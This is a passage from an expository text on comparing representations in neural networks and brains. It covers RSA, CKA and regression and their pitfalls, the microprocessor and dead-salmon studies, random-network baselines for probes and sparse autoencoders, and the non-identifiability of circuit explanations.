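X and Y hold the two layers' activations, minus each unit's average, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit. ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of M's squared entries. The entries of YᵀX measure how strongly each unit of one layer varies with each unit of the other. In the example, these entries are 4.5 and 22, and CKA is 504.25/(18.36 × 32.75), or 0.84.

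Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator of the CKA formula, which is written as a comparison between units, can also be computed by comparing similarities between stimuli. The matrix XXᵀ holds the similarity of every pair of stimuli in one layer, and YYᵀ holds the same for the other layer. Multiplying the matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the products gives the numerator. CKA is therefore close to RSA with a different measure of similarity.

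Neuroscientists also use regression to predict each recorded neuron from a layer's activation vector h:

predicted response = w · h + b

This works like a linear probe, but it predicts the neuron's response instead of a label. Researchers also test it on held-out stimuli, and often divide the result by a noise ceiling, an estimate of how well any model could do given the noise in the recordings. In 2014, Daniel Yamins and colleagues used regression to compare a convolutional network with the visual pathway of monkeys. As Barrett and colleagues recount, the network's middle layers best predicted activity in V4, an intermediate visual area, and its top layers best predicted activity in IT. Brain-Score, a public ranking of models, combines predictions of this kind with comparisons of behaviour. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the same approach to compare language units with the human language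 network.

Unlike RSA and CKA, regression gives different results depending on which layer is used to predict the other. Layer A predicts 99% of the variance in layer B, but B predicts only 62% of the variance in A. The 99% would mean little in a real study, because the regression fitted three numbers to four pictures and was not tested on held-out pictures.

### What each measure ignores

None of these scores change when we rotate a layer's activation space or multiply all its activations by the same number. The measures respond differently from one another when we scale some units more than others. For example, if we multiply one unit's activations by 10 and divide the next layer's weights from that unit by 10, the network's output doesn't change.

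| Measure | Original layer A | Unit 1 multiplied by 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of distances (RSA) | 0.77 | −0.44 |
| Linear CKA | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| Share of B's variance predicted from A | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Share of A's variance predicted from B | 0.62 | 0.08 |

If B were a brain recording and the two versions of A were competing models, regression would score them equally, while RSA and CKA would score the stretched version much lower. Regression is unaffected by scale only in the layer used to make the predictions. When the stretched layer is the target, unit 1 accounts for 98% of the variance to be explained, and B predicts that unit poorly.

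Researchers disagree about which differences a measure should ignore. Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring all invertible linear maps, even though the next layer can undo any of them. First, a measure that ignores them all gives the same score to every layer with at least as many units as there are stimuli, unless the layer's activation vectors are linearly dependent. Second, training is sensitive to the scale of activations, and networks that start from different random weights develop similar high-variance directions. A measure that ignores scale can't distinguish networks that share these directions from networks that share only low-variance ones.

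They also tested the measures on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. CKA matched the right layer 99.3% of the time and linear regression 45.4%. Two versions of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores all invertible linear maps, scored 1.4% and 10.6%. The test assumes that layers at the same depth should be the most similar, which is plausible for networks with identical designs. CKA's advantage did not extend to transformers, where all the measures did reasonably well.

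No similar test exists for comparisons between a network and a brain, because nobody knows the right match. Ansh Soni and colleagues concluded in 2024 that the choice of measure strongly affects which networks appear to resemble the brain. *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition* (2024) argues that different measures used in RSA pick out different mechanisms, and that nothing establishes which of these mechanisms matters for recognising objects. A claim that one model is more brain-like than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure used.

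### Similarity from noise

CKA can also be high for layers that have nothing in common. For two layers of p units whose activations on n stimuli are independent random noise, linear CKA is about

p / (n + p)

For two independent layers of random activations, each with 900 units, CKA is about 0.9 with 100 stimuli and about 0.1 with 8,100. The score is high with few stimuli because CKA includes each stimulus's similarity to itself. In a wide layer of random activations, these self-similarities are much larger than the similarities between different stimuli, so both layers have the same pattern of large values on the diagonal. RSA avoids this problem by using only pairs of different stimuli.

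An unbiased estimator of the statistic underlying CKA corrects for this bias, and *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) addresses the problem in both brain and network data. A simple check is to shuffle the stimuli in one system and recalculate the score.

The usual way to compare representations with fMRI is to estimate an activity pattern for each stimulus by regression and then compare the patterns. Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Representational structure or task structure?*, found that this procedure adds false structure to the similarity matrix, and they propose a Bayesian method that reduces the bias.

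### Different geometry, same performance

Two systems can perform similarly even when their score is low. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten copies of a nine-layer image classifier that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten classified between 84.4% and 85.9% of the test images correctly. For each layer, the team then calculated the 499,500 pairwise distances between 1,000 images and squared the correlation between the copies' distances to obtain the variance they shared.

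Copies of a nine-layer network trained from different random starts had highly similar representations in the first layer, but shared only 44% of the variance in the last. The lowest figure was 71% for a second design and 62% for AlexNet. In the nine-layer network, changing the random start reduced similarity about as much as training on completely different images of the same categories.

This is compatible with CKA's success at matching layers, because a layer can be more similar to its counterpart than to any other layer and still differ from it a good deal. The choice of distance also affects the result. Mehrer and colleagues obtained 44% with correlation distance (one minus the correlation between two activation vectors), but 74% with straight-line distance.

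The copies differed mostly in how they represented individual images. When the team averaged the activation vectors in each category and compared the distances between the ten averages, the copies shared 88% of the variance. Training requires a network to separate cats from dogs, but does not specify which cats should be close together. Training with dropout raised the overall shared variance from 44% to 65%. Mehrer and colleagues recommend treating networks like participants in an experiment and studying a group of them, since a single network's good match with a brain could be partly luck.

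Geometry can vary even between networks whose units work in the same way. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example with four ReLU units that encode a direction on a circle. Each unit is most active for a different direction, and these preferred directions are 90 degrees apart. The test stimuli are also four directions 90 degrees apart.

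If the preferred directions match the stimuli, each stimulus activates one unit with strength 1, and the similarity between any two stimuli, measured by the dot product of their activation vectors, is 0. If the preferred directions all turn by 45 degrees, each stimulus activates two units with strength 0.71 each. Neighbouring stimuli now share a unit, so their similarity is 0.5. Linear CKA between the two layers is 0.82 on these stimuli. The layers are still equally useful for any task that treats all directions alike, because subtracting the activations of opposite units recovers the direction exactly in both. They may not be equivalent for tasks in which particular directions matter.

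Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also found that ordinary training noise, or a penalty on activity, can make the preferred directions drift over time. A researcher who compared the network's geometry at two times could mistake this drift for a change in what the network does.

### Similar geometry, different features

Systems that use different features can also look alike if those features are correlated in the stimuli. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) call this the mimic effect in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. Suppose one system responds only to an object's shininess and another only to its shape. A balloon and a light bulb are similar in both respects, and a dog differs from them in both. The two systems would have similar distance matrices for pictures like these.

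To produce the effect in trained networks, Dujmović and colleagues added one coloured pixel to every image in a ten-category dataset. The pixel's position identified the category. They chose the ten positions so that categories far apart in a normally trained network also had pixels far apart in the image. A network trained on these images relied entirely on the pixel, classifying images perfectly with it but performing near chance without it.

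When the test images contained the pixel, this network's geometry matched that of the normal network almost as closely as two normal networks match each other. The similarity score was low on images without the pixel. It was also much lower when the team placed the pixels so that the distances between them were unrelated or negatively related to the distances in the normal network.

The team repeated the experiment with recordings from macaque IT, using a small patch instead of a pixel. A network that relied on the patch matched the macaque data as well as one trained on ordinary photographs did. Judging by RSA alone, researchers would have had no reason to prefer the network trained on photographs as a model of the monkey's vision.

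The experimenters copied the layout of the patches from the brain's distances, so these results show that the mimic effect is possible, but not that it is common. Dujmović and colleagues argue that the effect is plausible with ordinary datasets because their categories form a hierarchy. Cats and dogs, for example, resemble each other more than either resembles an aeroplane in shape, in colour and in texture. In the comparison of people and monkeys, animate and inanimate objects were also further apart than human faces and human bodies in both species. Much of a high score could come from a division like this, which many different features would produce.

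Researchers can address this by choosing stimuli that separate the candidate features, such as shiny dogs and matt light bulbs. Testing on images without the pixel also separated the features and revealed the difference. A later paper by the same group, *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, notes that networks with high RSA scores still fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology, which typically vary one feature at a time.

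### Features that dominate the geometry

Even when two systems use the same features, the measures may detect only some of them. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Each network had two outputs:

easy feature = A

hard feature = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

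The easy feature is the value of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, which extends XOR from two inputs to four. The networks learned both features perfectly, even on new strings, and used them in the same way, since each determined one output. Yet in the last hidden layer, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the activations, while the hard one explained about 5%.

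RSA and CKA give more weight to directions with more variance. If a layer encoded an easy feature with variance 50 and an independent hard feature with variance 5, its linear CKA would be 0.995 with a layer that encoded only the easy feature and 0.10 with one that encoded only the hard feature. The real networks showed a similar pattern. RSA scores were high between networks trained on both features and those trained only on the easy one, but very low between networks trained on both and those trained only on the hard one. Two networks that computed the same hard features could be less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. Using cosine distance instead of Euclidean distance made little difference.

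The hard feature affected the network's output even though it accounted for little of the variance. When Lampinen and colleagues added the difference between the average activations for the hard feature's two values to the network's activations, the output for that feature flipped while the output for the easy feature stayed the same. Flipping the output for the hard feature also took a smaller change than flipping it for the easy one.

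They found two main causes for the imbalance. The first is that networks learn easy features earlier, and features learned earlier take up more variance. Training on the hard feature first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The second is that networks can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways. For XOR, one network might detect "at least one" and "both", while another detects "only the first" and "only the second". Their activations would differ even though they give the same answers. When the team trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern of its four inputs as part of its representation, the gap disappeared.

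The easy feature does not always dominate. Some image networks with residual connections represented shape more strongly than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Dropout combined with Adam, a common training algorithm, slightly favoured the hard feature by the end of training.

If brains have a similar imbalance, regression onto brain recordings is vulnerable too. Suppose an easy feature explains 50% of the variance in a brain area and a hard one explains another 5%. A model with only the easy feature can predict 50% of the variance and a model with both can predict 55%, so the first gets 91% of the second's score even though it can't do the hard part of the task.

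*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out a related problem with noise ceilings. Researchers often estimate the ceiling by predicting one person's brain activity from another's, and treat whatever they can't predict as noise. But some of the unpredicted activity may come from features that the two brains compute in different ways. In the paper's experiments, networks trained on hard features matched a network trained on several easy features better than they matched one another. A model that could not do the hard tasks would therefore exceed a ceiling estimated by comparing the networks that could.

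Ignoring variance would not easily solve the problem, because most low-variance directions in these networks are noise. Researchers can confirm that a feature matters by changing the activations, but they first have to find it, often with methods that favour high variance. Lampinen and colleagues therefore recommend starting from a full description of what a system can do. If a network answers questions about the hard feature correctly, its activations must contain that information, however little variance the feature explains.

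### Why different systems converge

Despite these problems, researchers can use similarity scores to make predictions about a network and check them with other methods. Kornblith and colleagues made an image classifier eight times as deep by repeating its layers. CKA was high between the last layer and more than half of the others, suggesting that those layers added little. Linear probes confirmed this, as their accuracy stopped improving less than halfway through the network. CKA also showed that networks trained on two different image collections had similar early layers, and that these layers were much less similar to those of untrained networks.

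Many studies have found similarities between systems with different designs. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which is that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable. Huh's team used a variant of CKA that counts only pairs of stimuli that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both systems (*RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula). This variant therefore tests fine detail, which is where the networks that Mehrer and colleagues trained differed most.

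Convergence is far from complete. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) trains a classifier on each system's activity and compares the strength of the classifiers' decisions image by image. It found that models with similar designs and training resembled one another much more than models from different families. Although the models had trained on the same dataset, they were not significantly more alike than two monkeys.

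Lampinen and colleagues see two possible explanations for the convergence that does exist. Different systems may share mainly the easiest features, which then dominate every comparison. This could explain why very different models predict brain activity about equally well. More optimistically, a task may have only a few efficient solutions, and learning may tend to find them. Researchers could test these explanations using stimuli that have the same easy features and differ only in the hard ones. If the systems still had similar geometry, easy features could not be the whole explanation.

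Comparison with untrained networks helps show how much similarity depends on learning. In the experiment with two features, a linear readout recovered the easy one from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Random weights could therefore be enough to predict a brain response that depends on such a feature. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that untrained language models predicted some brain responses to language, although training usually improved the predictions. Researchers need to subtract the score of an untrained copy to find out how much of a model's brain score comes from learning.

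## Trying the methods on systems whose answer is known

Researchers can test a method by comparing its results on a network and an untrained copy, which has learned nothing. They can also apply the method to a system that people understand completely and check whether it recovers what they know.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

In a 2002 essay, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik asked whether a biologist could fix a radio. As Brown (2014) retells the argument in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, an engineer would trace the parts and draw a circuit diagram, while a biologist would remove one transistor from each of a hundred radios and see which ones buzzed.

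*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) describes a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Another team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect. The resulting simulation gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording ran it for ten simulated seconds on each of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour. Nobody played the games, so the chip only started them up.

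Engineers understand this chip at every level. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and switches on the parts that carry it out. Registers hold numbers, and an arithmetic unit adds and subtracts them. The arithmetic unit contains one-bit adders, each adder contains logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. Jonas and Kording asked whether the methods of neuroscience would lead towards this description.

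"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" first tested lesions by forcing each transistor permanently on, one at a time, and checking whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) Each transistor belongs to a simple component, such as an adder, that any program can use. A lesion stops only one game when that game's start-up code happens to need the component and the other two games' code does not. Someone who knew nothing about the chip might wrongly conclude that some of the 186 were "*Donkey Kong* transistors". If one lesion stops only *Donkey Kong* and another stops only *Space Invaders*, the two form a double dissociation, although the chip has no module for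 either game.

Jonas and Kording measured tuning by treating each switch from off to on as a nerve cell's pulse. They counted a transistor's switches over the last 100 time steps and plotted the count against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, and some of their curves had a single peak, like that of a nerve cell tuned to one angle. But none of the five examples they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. The tuning probably arose because both the picture and the chip's activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

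The correlations were also misleading. Most pairs in a sample of 64 transistors were almost uncorrelated, but assuming that the transistors acted independently led to badly wrong predictions of how many would switch on together. Neuroscientists have found the same combination of weak pairwise correlations and strong collective activity in brains, and often hope to use it to learn how neurons interact.

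Average activity in small regions of the chip had rhythms like those of brain tissue, but these rhythms were by-products of the computation. To infer which regions influence which, Jonas and Kording applied Granger causality to these averages. This method tests whether one region's past activity helps predict another's future activity. It correctly detected the registers' effect on the accumulator, the register that holds running results. However, it missed the reverse effect in *Pitfall*, and in *Donkey Kong* it indicated communication between two parts of the decoder that work independently.

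Finally, they reduced the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns over time and compared these with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. Some patterns closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. Both signals are important to the chip, but knowing about them reveals little about how it processes information. They also chose the number six by hand, because it gave the most interpretable results.

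Many of these findings are true. Some transistors respond differently as brightness changes, the clock can be decoded from the chip's activity, and a game fails without certain transistors. Of the five claims about a part, the methods produced evidence for response, decodability and necessity. The engineer's description belongs to the fifth claim, a known mechanism, and more data of the same kind would not have produced it.

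### Objections to the microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording acknowledge that people should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, since neurons have far more inputs than transistors and evolution does not work like a small team of designers. But they see little reason to expect these methods to do better on brains, which also have modules that can change how they respond and rhythms that may act as clocks.

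NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* notes that damage to a brain usually modifies behaviour, whereas damage to a chip tends to leave it working or crash it. In one experiment on zebrafish larvae, destroying cells in an area thought to be important for swimming made the fish swim more often. Some of the contrast comes from the measurement, though, because Jonas and Kording recorded only whether a first picture appeared. Comparing the pictures themselves might have revealed subtler damage.

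Jonas and Kording acknowledge that better experiments might also have succeeded. If the chip had repeated a single addition, lesions could have identified the transistors that addition requires. Anyone who already suspected that processors contain adders could have searched for one. NeuWrite West instead suggests stimulation, in which an experimenter sets the inputs of one transistor and records its output, then does the same for a gate, an adder and each larger part in turn. This should work on a chip, where the parts have clear boundaries, but nobody knows what the modules of a brain are or whether they form such a hierarchy. Researchers who study artificial networks can run all of these experiments but have the same difficulty choosing modules.

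Another objection concerns what counts as understanding. Jonas and Kording compare each result with a textbook description of the chip and judge that it falls short, but they do not measure by how much. They mention several possible standards for understanding a system, such as being able to repair it, to replace one part with a synthetic substitute, or to state what problem it solves, what procedure it follows and how its physical parts carry that out. A method can satisfy one of these standards and fail another. The wiring diagram was enough to build a perfect simulation that could replace the chip, but a person who had only the diagram would still not know what an adder is or where to find it.

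### Tests on artificial networks

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues that artificial networks are better than a processor for testing these tools. Like brains, they work in parallel and learn their connections rather than having them designed. But some tools still can't be tested fairly this way, such as those that analyse internal noise or electrical rhythms, which most artificial networks don't naturally have.

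Nobody knows in advance what algorithm a trained network uses, and Lindsay counts this as an advantage. An analyst who knows the answer may steer towards it without noticing. In place of a known answer, Lindsay proposes to grade each method by what happens when researchers act on its results:

1. The analysis gives nothing, or nothing that anyone can interpret.
2. It gives an intuition too vague to guide an experiment.
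3. It suggests a specific experiment, but the experiment does not turn out as predicted.
4. It suggests a specific experiment, and the result confirms the prediction.

Suppose a network classifies noisy pictures of digits, and an analysis separates its activity into patterns related to the digit and patterns related to the noise. If the analysis is right, removing the noise patterns should make the network more accurate, which a researcher can test. Lindsay also recommends choosing the methods and networks beforehand and reporting every outcome, so that failures are not left out.

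A confirmed prediction is good evidence for the part of an explanation that produced it, but it doesn't show what the method missed. To find that out, researchers need to know the full answer. They can avoid the bias that worries Lindsay by building the answer into artificial data and scoring the method's results with a formula.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders in this way. They made up 3,200 features, each a random direction in a space of 100 dimensions, and built artificial activation vectors from them:

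x = sum over features of (1 if the feature is active, otherwise 0) × strength × direction

About 20 features were active in each vector. The autoencoders had 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at once, matching the planted features. The team counted a planted feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. They also measured explained variance, the usual score for how well an autoencoder rebuilds its input.

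When every planted feature was equally common, a TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, and one found 3 of the 3,200. TopK allows the same number of active features for every input, and Korznikov and colleagues think this strict limit left it fewer other ways to rebuild the vectors.

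The team then made some features much more common than others, as they probably are in language. The rarest appeared in about one vector in 316,000 and the most common in one in 16. All four autoencoders now explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The uneven frequencies explain much of the gap between variance explained and features recovered. With frequencies spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over this range, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all activity. An autoencoder can therefore achieve most of its variance score while missing over 90% of the features.

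The planted data follow the superposition hypothesis exactly, with independent features that point in random directions, so a real network may be easier or harder to analyse. Researchers can instead write an algorithm and compile it into a network's weights. They then know the correct circuit as well as the correct features, but the compiled network may be tidier than a trained one.

### A dead salmon in a scanner

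A method also has to report nothing when there is nothing to find. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in an fMRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what the people were feeling. They then compared each voxel's signal during the photographs with its signal during rest.

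Of 8,064 voxels, 16 were significant at p < 0.001, several of them in a cluster inside the salmon's brain cavity. At that threshold, about one voxel in a thousand passes by chance, or about eight in a volume this size. The fish could not have been thinking about the photographs, but the scanner's signal contains noise, and across thousands of tests some of that noise was likely to correlate with the photographs by chance.

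Many researchers at the time tried to control such false positives by choosing a strict threshold and ignoring very small clusters. This is unreliable because noise in neighbouring voxels is correlated, so false positives also come in clusters. Bennett and colleagues' journal article on the same experiment reported that 193 of 260 studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 made a proper correction, while about a quarter did not.

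Artificial networks allow even more tests than a brain scan. The language localizer tested 131,072 units in Llama-3.1-8B. If none of them distinguished sentences from non-words, testing each at p = 0.05 would still be expected to produce

131,072 × 0.05 ≈ 6,550

significant units. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here it gives 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004, and keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. A unit would need a t-value a little above 5 to pass. A t of 4.4, which looks overwhelming for a single unit, would not be enough, since one or two units in 131,072 should reach it by chance in one direction or the other.

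The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when the tests are related, as they are for neighbouring voxels or for the same coordinate at successive depths of a network. It may then discard real effects. Another approach is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and looks for the last one that satisfies

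p at rank k ≤ (k / number of tests) × 0.05

Every result up to that rank counts as a discovery. If 10,000 of the 131,072 units pass, the cut-off is about p = 0.0038, and up to 500 of them are likely to be false. A researcher who wants a set of units to study may accept that, but one who wants to name a particular unit probably should not. Under either correction, the salmon had no active voxels, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the 5% limit to 25%.

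### Choosing and measuring with the same data

Neuroscientists call it circular analysis, or double dipping, when researchers pick the units with the largest effect and then use the same data to report how large the effect is. Some units are picked partly because chance raised their measured effect, so the reported effect is inflated. Correcting for the number of tests does not prevent this error.

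If none of the 131,072 units has a real preference, the top 1% will still have an average t of about 2.7 on the data used to pick them. With 240 stimuli of each kind, this inflation makes them appear to respond to sentences a quarter of a standard deviation more strongly than to non-words, but the average difference on new stimuli is zero.

The remedy is to select on one part of the data and measure on another. Bennett and colleagues note that a researcher may use a looser threshold to define a region, provided that the real test uses separate, independent data. Scientific American's *Lessons from a dead fish* reports that researchers at the US National Institute of Mental Health found such errors, unintentional biases that could distort the conclusions, in almost half of the neuroimaging studies they analyzed from well-known journals.

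### Sentiment in a random network

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the salmon experiment on a BERT language model with random weights. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the model and, for each sentence, averages the activation vectors of all the tokens in a layer. It then looks for correlations between sentiment and the main directions of variation in these averages.

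Several directions in several layers correlate with sentiment at p < 0.05. This is the same error as in the salmon study, and according to the paper, correcting for multiple tests should remove it. But a probe trained on the same layers also does better than chance at predicting the sentiment of sentences it has not seen, and the correction will not remove that result.

The probe can predict sentiment even from a random network, because the average activation over a sentence still depends on words like "awful" and "wonderful". But it would be wrong to conclude that the network had computed the sentiment.

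To catch this mistake, the paper compares a trained network with many copies whose weights are random. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on each copy and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The results depend on the property:

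- **Sentiment.** Probes on every layer of the trained BERT easily beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on the random copies. Later layers came closer to a difference.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT beat the random copies, and by much less than they beat the strategy of always giving the most common answer.
- **Places on a map.** The initial word vectors of a small model, Pythia-160M, already allowed a probe to explain about 45% of the variation in where places are. Passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The last layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

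The first result shows only that this probe, on averaged vectors, can't separate what BERT computes from what the words supply. BERT may still represent sentiment. The map result qualifies the well-known finding that a language model's layers carry a map of the world. They do, but in this small model much of the map is already present before the first layer runs.

Randomising the layers but keeping the trained word vectors, as in the map experiment, tests what the trained layers add. Randomising a single block tests whether that block matters. The random rotation of AlexNet's channels tested whether single units are special compared with random combinations of them, and control tasks test how much a probe can learn by itself.

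### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

The main argument for using sparse autoencoders is that their features are interpretable, so it matters a great deal whether features from random networks look as interpretable as features from trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of each. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge whether the marked words in a passage activate the feature.

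In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. So the descriptions of features from random networks were accurate, and the scores correctly reflected that.

The features themselves differed, however. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across different tokens. In trained models the spread grew with depth, as expected if later layers respond to more abstract things. In the random versions, features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A description like "active on the word 'dog'" is easy to write and check, so it scores highly, but the feature repeats what was in the input.

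Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure comes from language. Any particular word is rare, and a random network largely preserves, and may even sharpen, the pattern of rare, separate items that an autoencoder is built to find. The scores can work better when the input has less of this pattern. In an earlier study of chess, autoencoders found considerably more meaningful structure in trained transformers than in random ones. Interpretability scores also separated trained from random models when the models were small. Heap and colleagues' evidence is against using an average interpretability score to show that autoencoders find something of value in trained models, though they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of value there.

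Korznikov and colleagues randomised part of the autoencoder instead of the model. They trained autoencoders on activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B in which either the feature directions or the weights that determine when a feature is active stayed at or near their random starting values.

| Measure | Fully trained autoencoder | Constrained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
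| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In one version, each feature direction only had to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its random starting direction. Up to 36% of its squared length could therefore lie outside the starting direction, so training could still adapt the features considerably. Even so, the result weakens the case for treating these four scores as proof that an autoencoder has found the model's own features, because directions kept near random starting points score nearly as well.

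### When several explanations fit

A finding that survives all of these checks may still be one of several explanations that fit equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available evidence could, in principle, single out one value for it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations of networks are identifiable in this sense.

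Researchers trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. They first looked for circuits that reproduced the network's answers, then tried to interpret the units in each one. Many different circuits reproduced the answers perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations.

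They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that carry out its steps. To test a match, they replaced the units' activations with those from another input and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. They tried only two algorithms, and each matched the network perfectly in several different places.

Some of this freedom comes from the choice of threshold. Suppose a unit adds the two conditions, so its activation is 0 when neither holds, 1 when one holds and 2 when both do. An analyst who counts any activation above 0.5 as "yes" will say that the unit detects "at least one", while an analyst who sets the threshold at 1.5 will say that it detects "both". Both descriptions fit the recordings without error. A task with more possible inputs would rule out some interpretations, but a larger network also has many more candidates,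 so there is no reason to assume that the problem disappears with size.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two sources of the problem. Underspecification means that the evidence is too weak to choose between explanations, and it mainly affects methods that only predict, such as probes and sparse autoencoders. For example, many probes may fit the same labels but give different predictions on new inputs. The remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation, for instance by requiring a simple probe. Overdetermination means that the network itself contains several pathways that are each enough to produce the behaviour. It mainly affects ablation and the search for circuits, and the remedy is to test the network with further interventions.

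The paper illustrates overdetermination with two units, A and B, that both copy an input of 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either unit is 1, so the units are redundant, like the pair that single lesions fail to detect. A alone reproduces the output on every input when B is set to 0, and B alone does the same when A is set to 0. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because the two circuits are the same size and play identical roles. Forcing one unit to 1 while the input is 0 does distinguish them.

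| | Correct on ordinary inputs | Output when A is forced to 1 | Output when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | – | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | Yes | 1 | 1 |

Only the circuit with both units agrees with the network in every test. If one of the explanations being compared is exactly right, adding interventions can only rule out its competitors. The interventions to add are obvious in this example, but finding them in a large network, where a spare pathway may become active only in certain contexts, is an unsolved problem.

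Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues point out that if an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and help people control it, two explanations that do so equally well are both acceptable. Someone who believes that the network follows one true algorithm needs evidence that rules out the other explanations. In either case, the paper on dead salmons recommends reporting all the explanations that fit. Reporting them all is useful even to a researcher who cares only about control, because if the report names only circuit A and an engineer removes A to stop an unwanted behaviour, circuit B will go on producing it.

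## Where comparison with brains helps and where it misleads

When several explanations of a network fit the evidence equally well, it is tempting to prefer the one that resembles something in the brain. The argument for doing so has roughly this form:

1. A method or conclusion holds for brains.
2. It holds because brains have a certain property.
3. The artificial network has the same property.
4. No other difference between the two gets in the way.
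5. So the method or conclusion holds for the network too.

Double dissociations can appear in systems without modules, and lesions and tuning curves failed to explain a simple processor, yet people often take the first premise for granted. Applying these methods to a language model doesn't make them more reliable.

Judging the second premise requires knowing why a method works. The human language localizer works partly because it accepts voxels only from five brain areas where most people show the effect. A language model has no such areas, so its localizer can pick units anywhere. Ablation depends much less on anything special about brains, because changing a part and watching what happens is a way to learn about causes in any system.

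### Regions, cells and signs

The third and fourth premises fail in more specific ways. A standard transformer, for example, has no spatial layout. A researcher could reorder the 3,072 MLP neurons in a layer of GPT-2 Small, rearrange the weights to match, and get a model with exactly the same outputs, so no two neurons in the layer are closer together than any other two. Transformers also lack the brain's pressure to keep connections short. A "region" of a language model is therefore just a list of units that a researcher chose by some rule.

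A stroke cuts off the blood supply to a patch of tissue, so a patient can have two symptoms together merely because the cells behind them are neighbours. If damaged language models don't show the classical aphasia syndromes, they may process language differently from people, or the syndromes may be missing because nothing in a model groups damage the way an artery does.

Residual-stream coordinates are even less like cells. Rotating the stream changes its coordinates but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A localizer would then pick a different 1% of the coordinates, and setting those to zero could do a different amount of damage. The result therefore depends partly on the choice of coordinates. Cells don't have this problem, because each one is a physical object that sends its own pulses.

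Coordinates can also be negative, while a cell's firing rate can't, and this breaks several borrowed measures:

- A coordinate that averages 2 for one class and −1 for the rest has a class selectivity index of (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3, on a scale that should end at 1.
- A coordinate that is about 2 for sentences and −2 for non-words separates them easily. The language localizer ignores signs, so it would see no difference.
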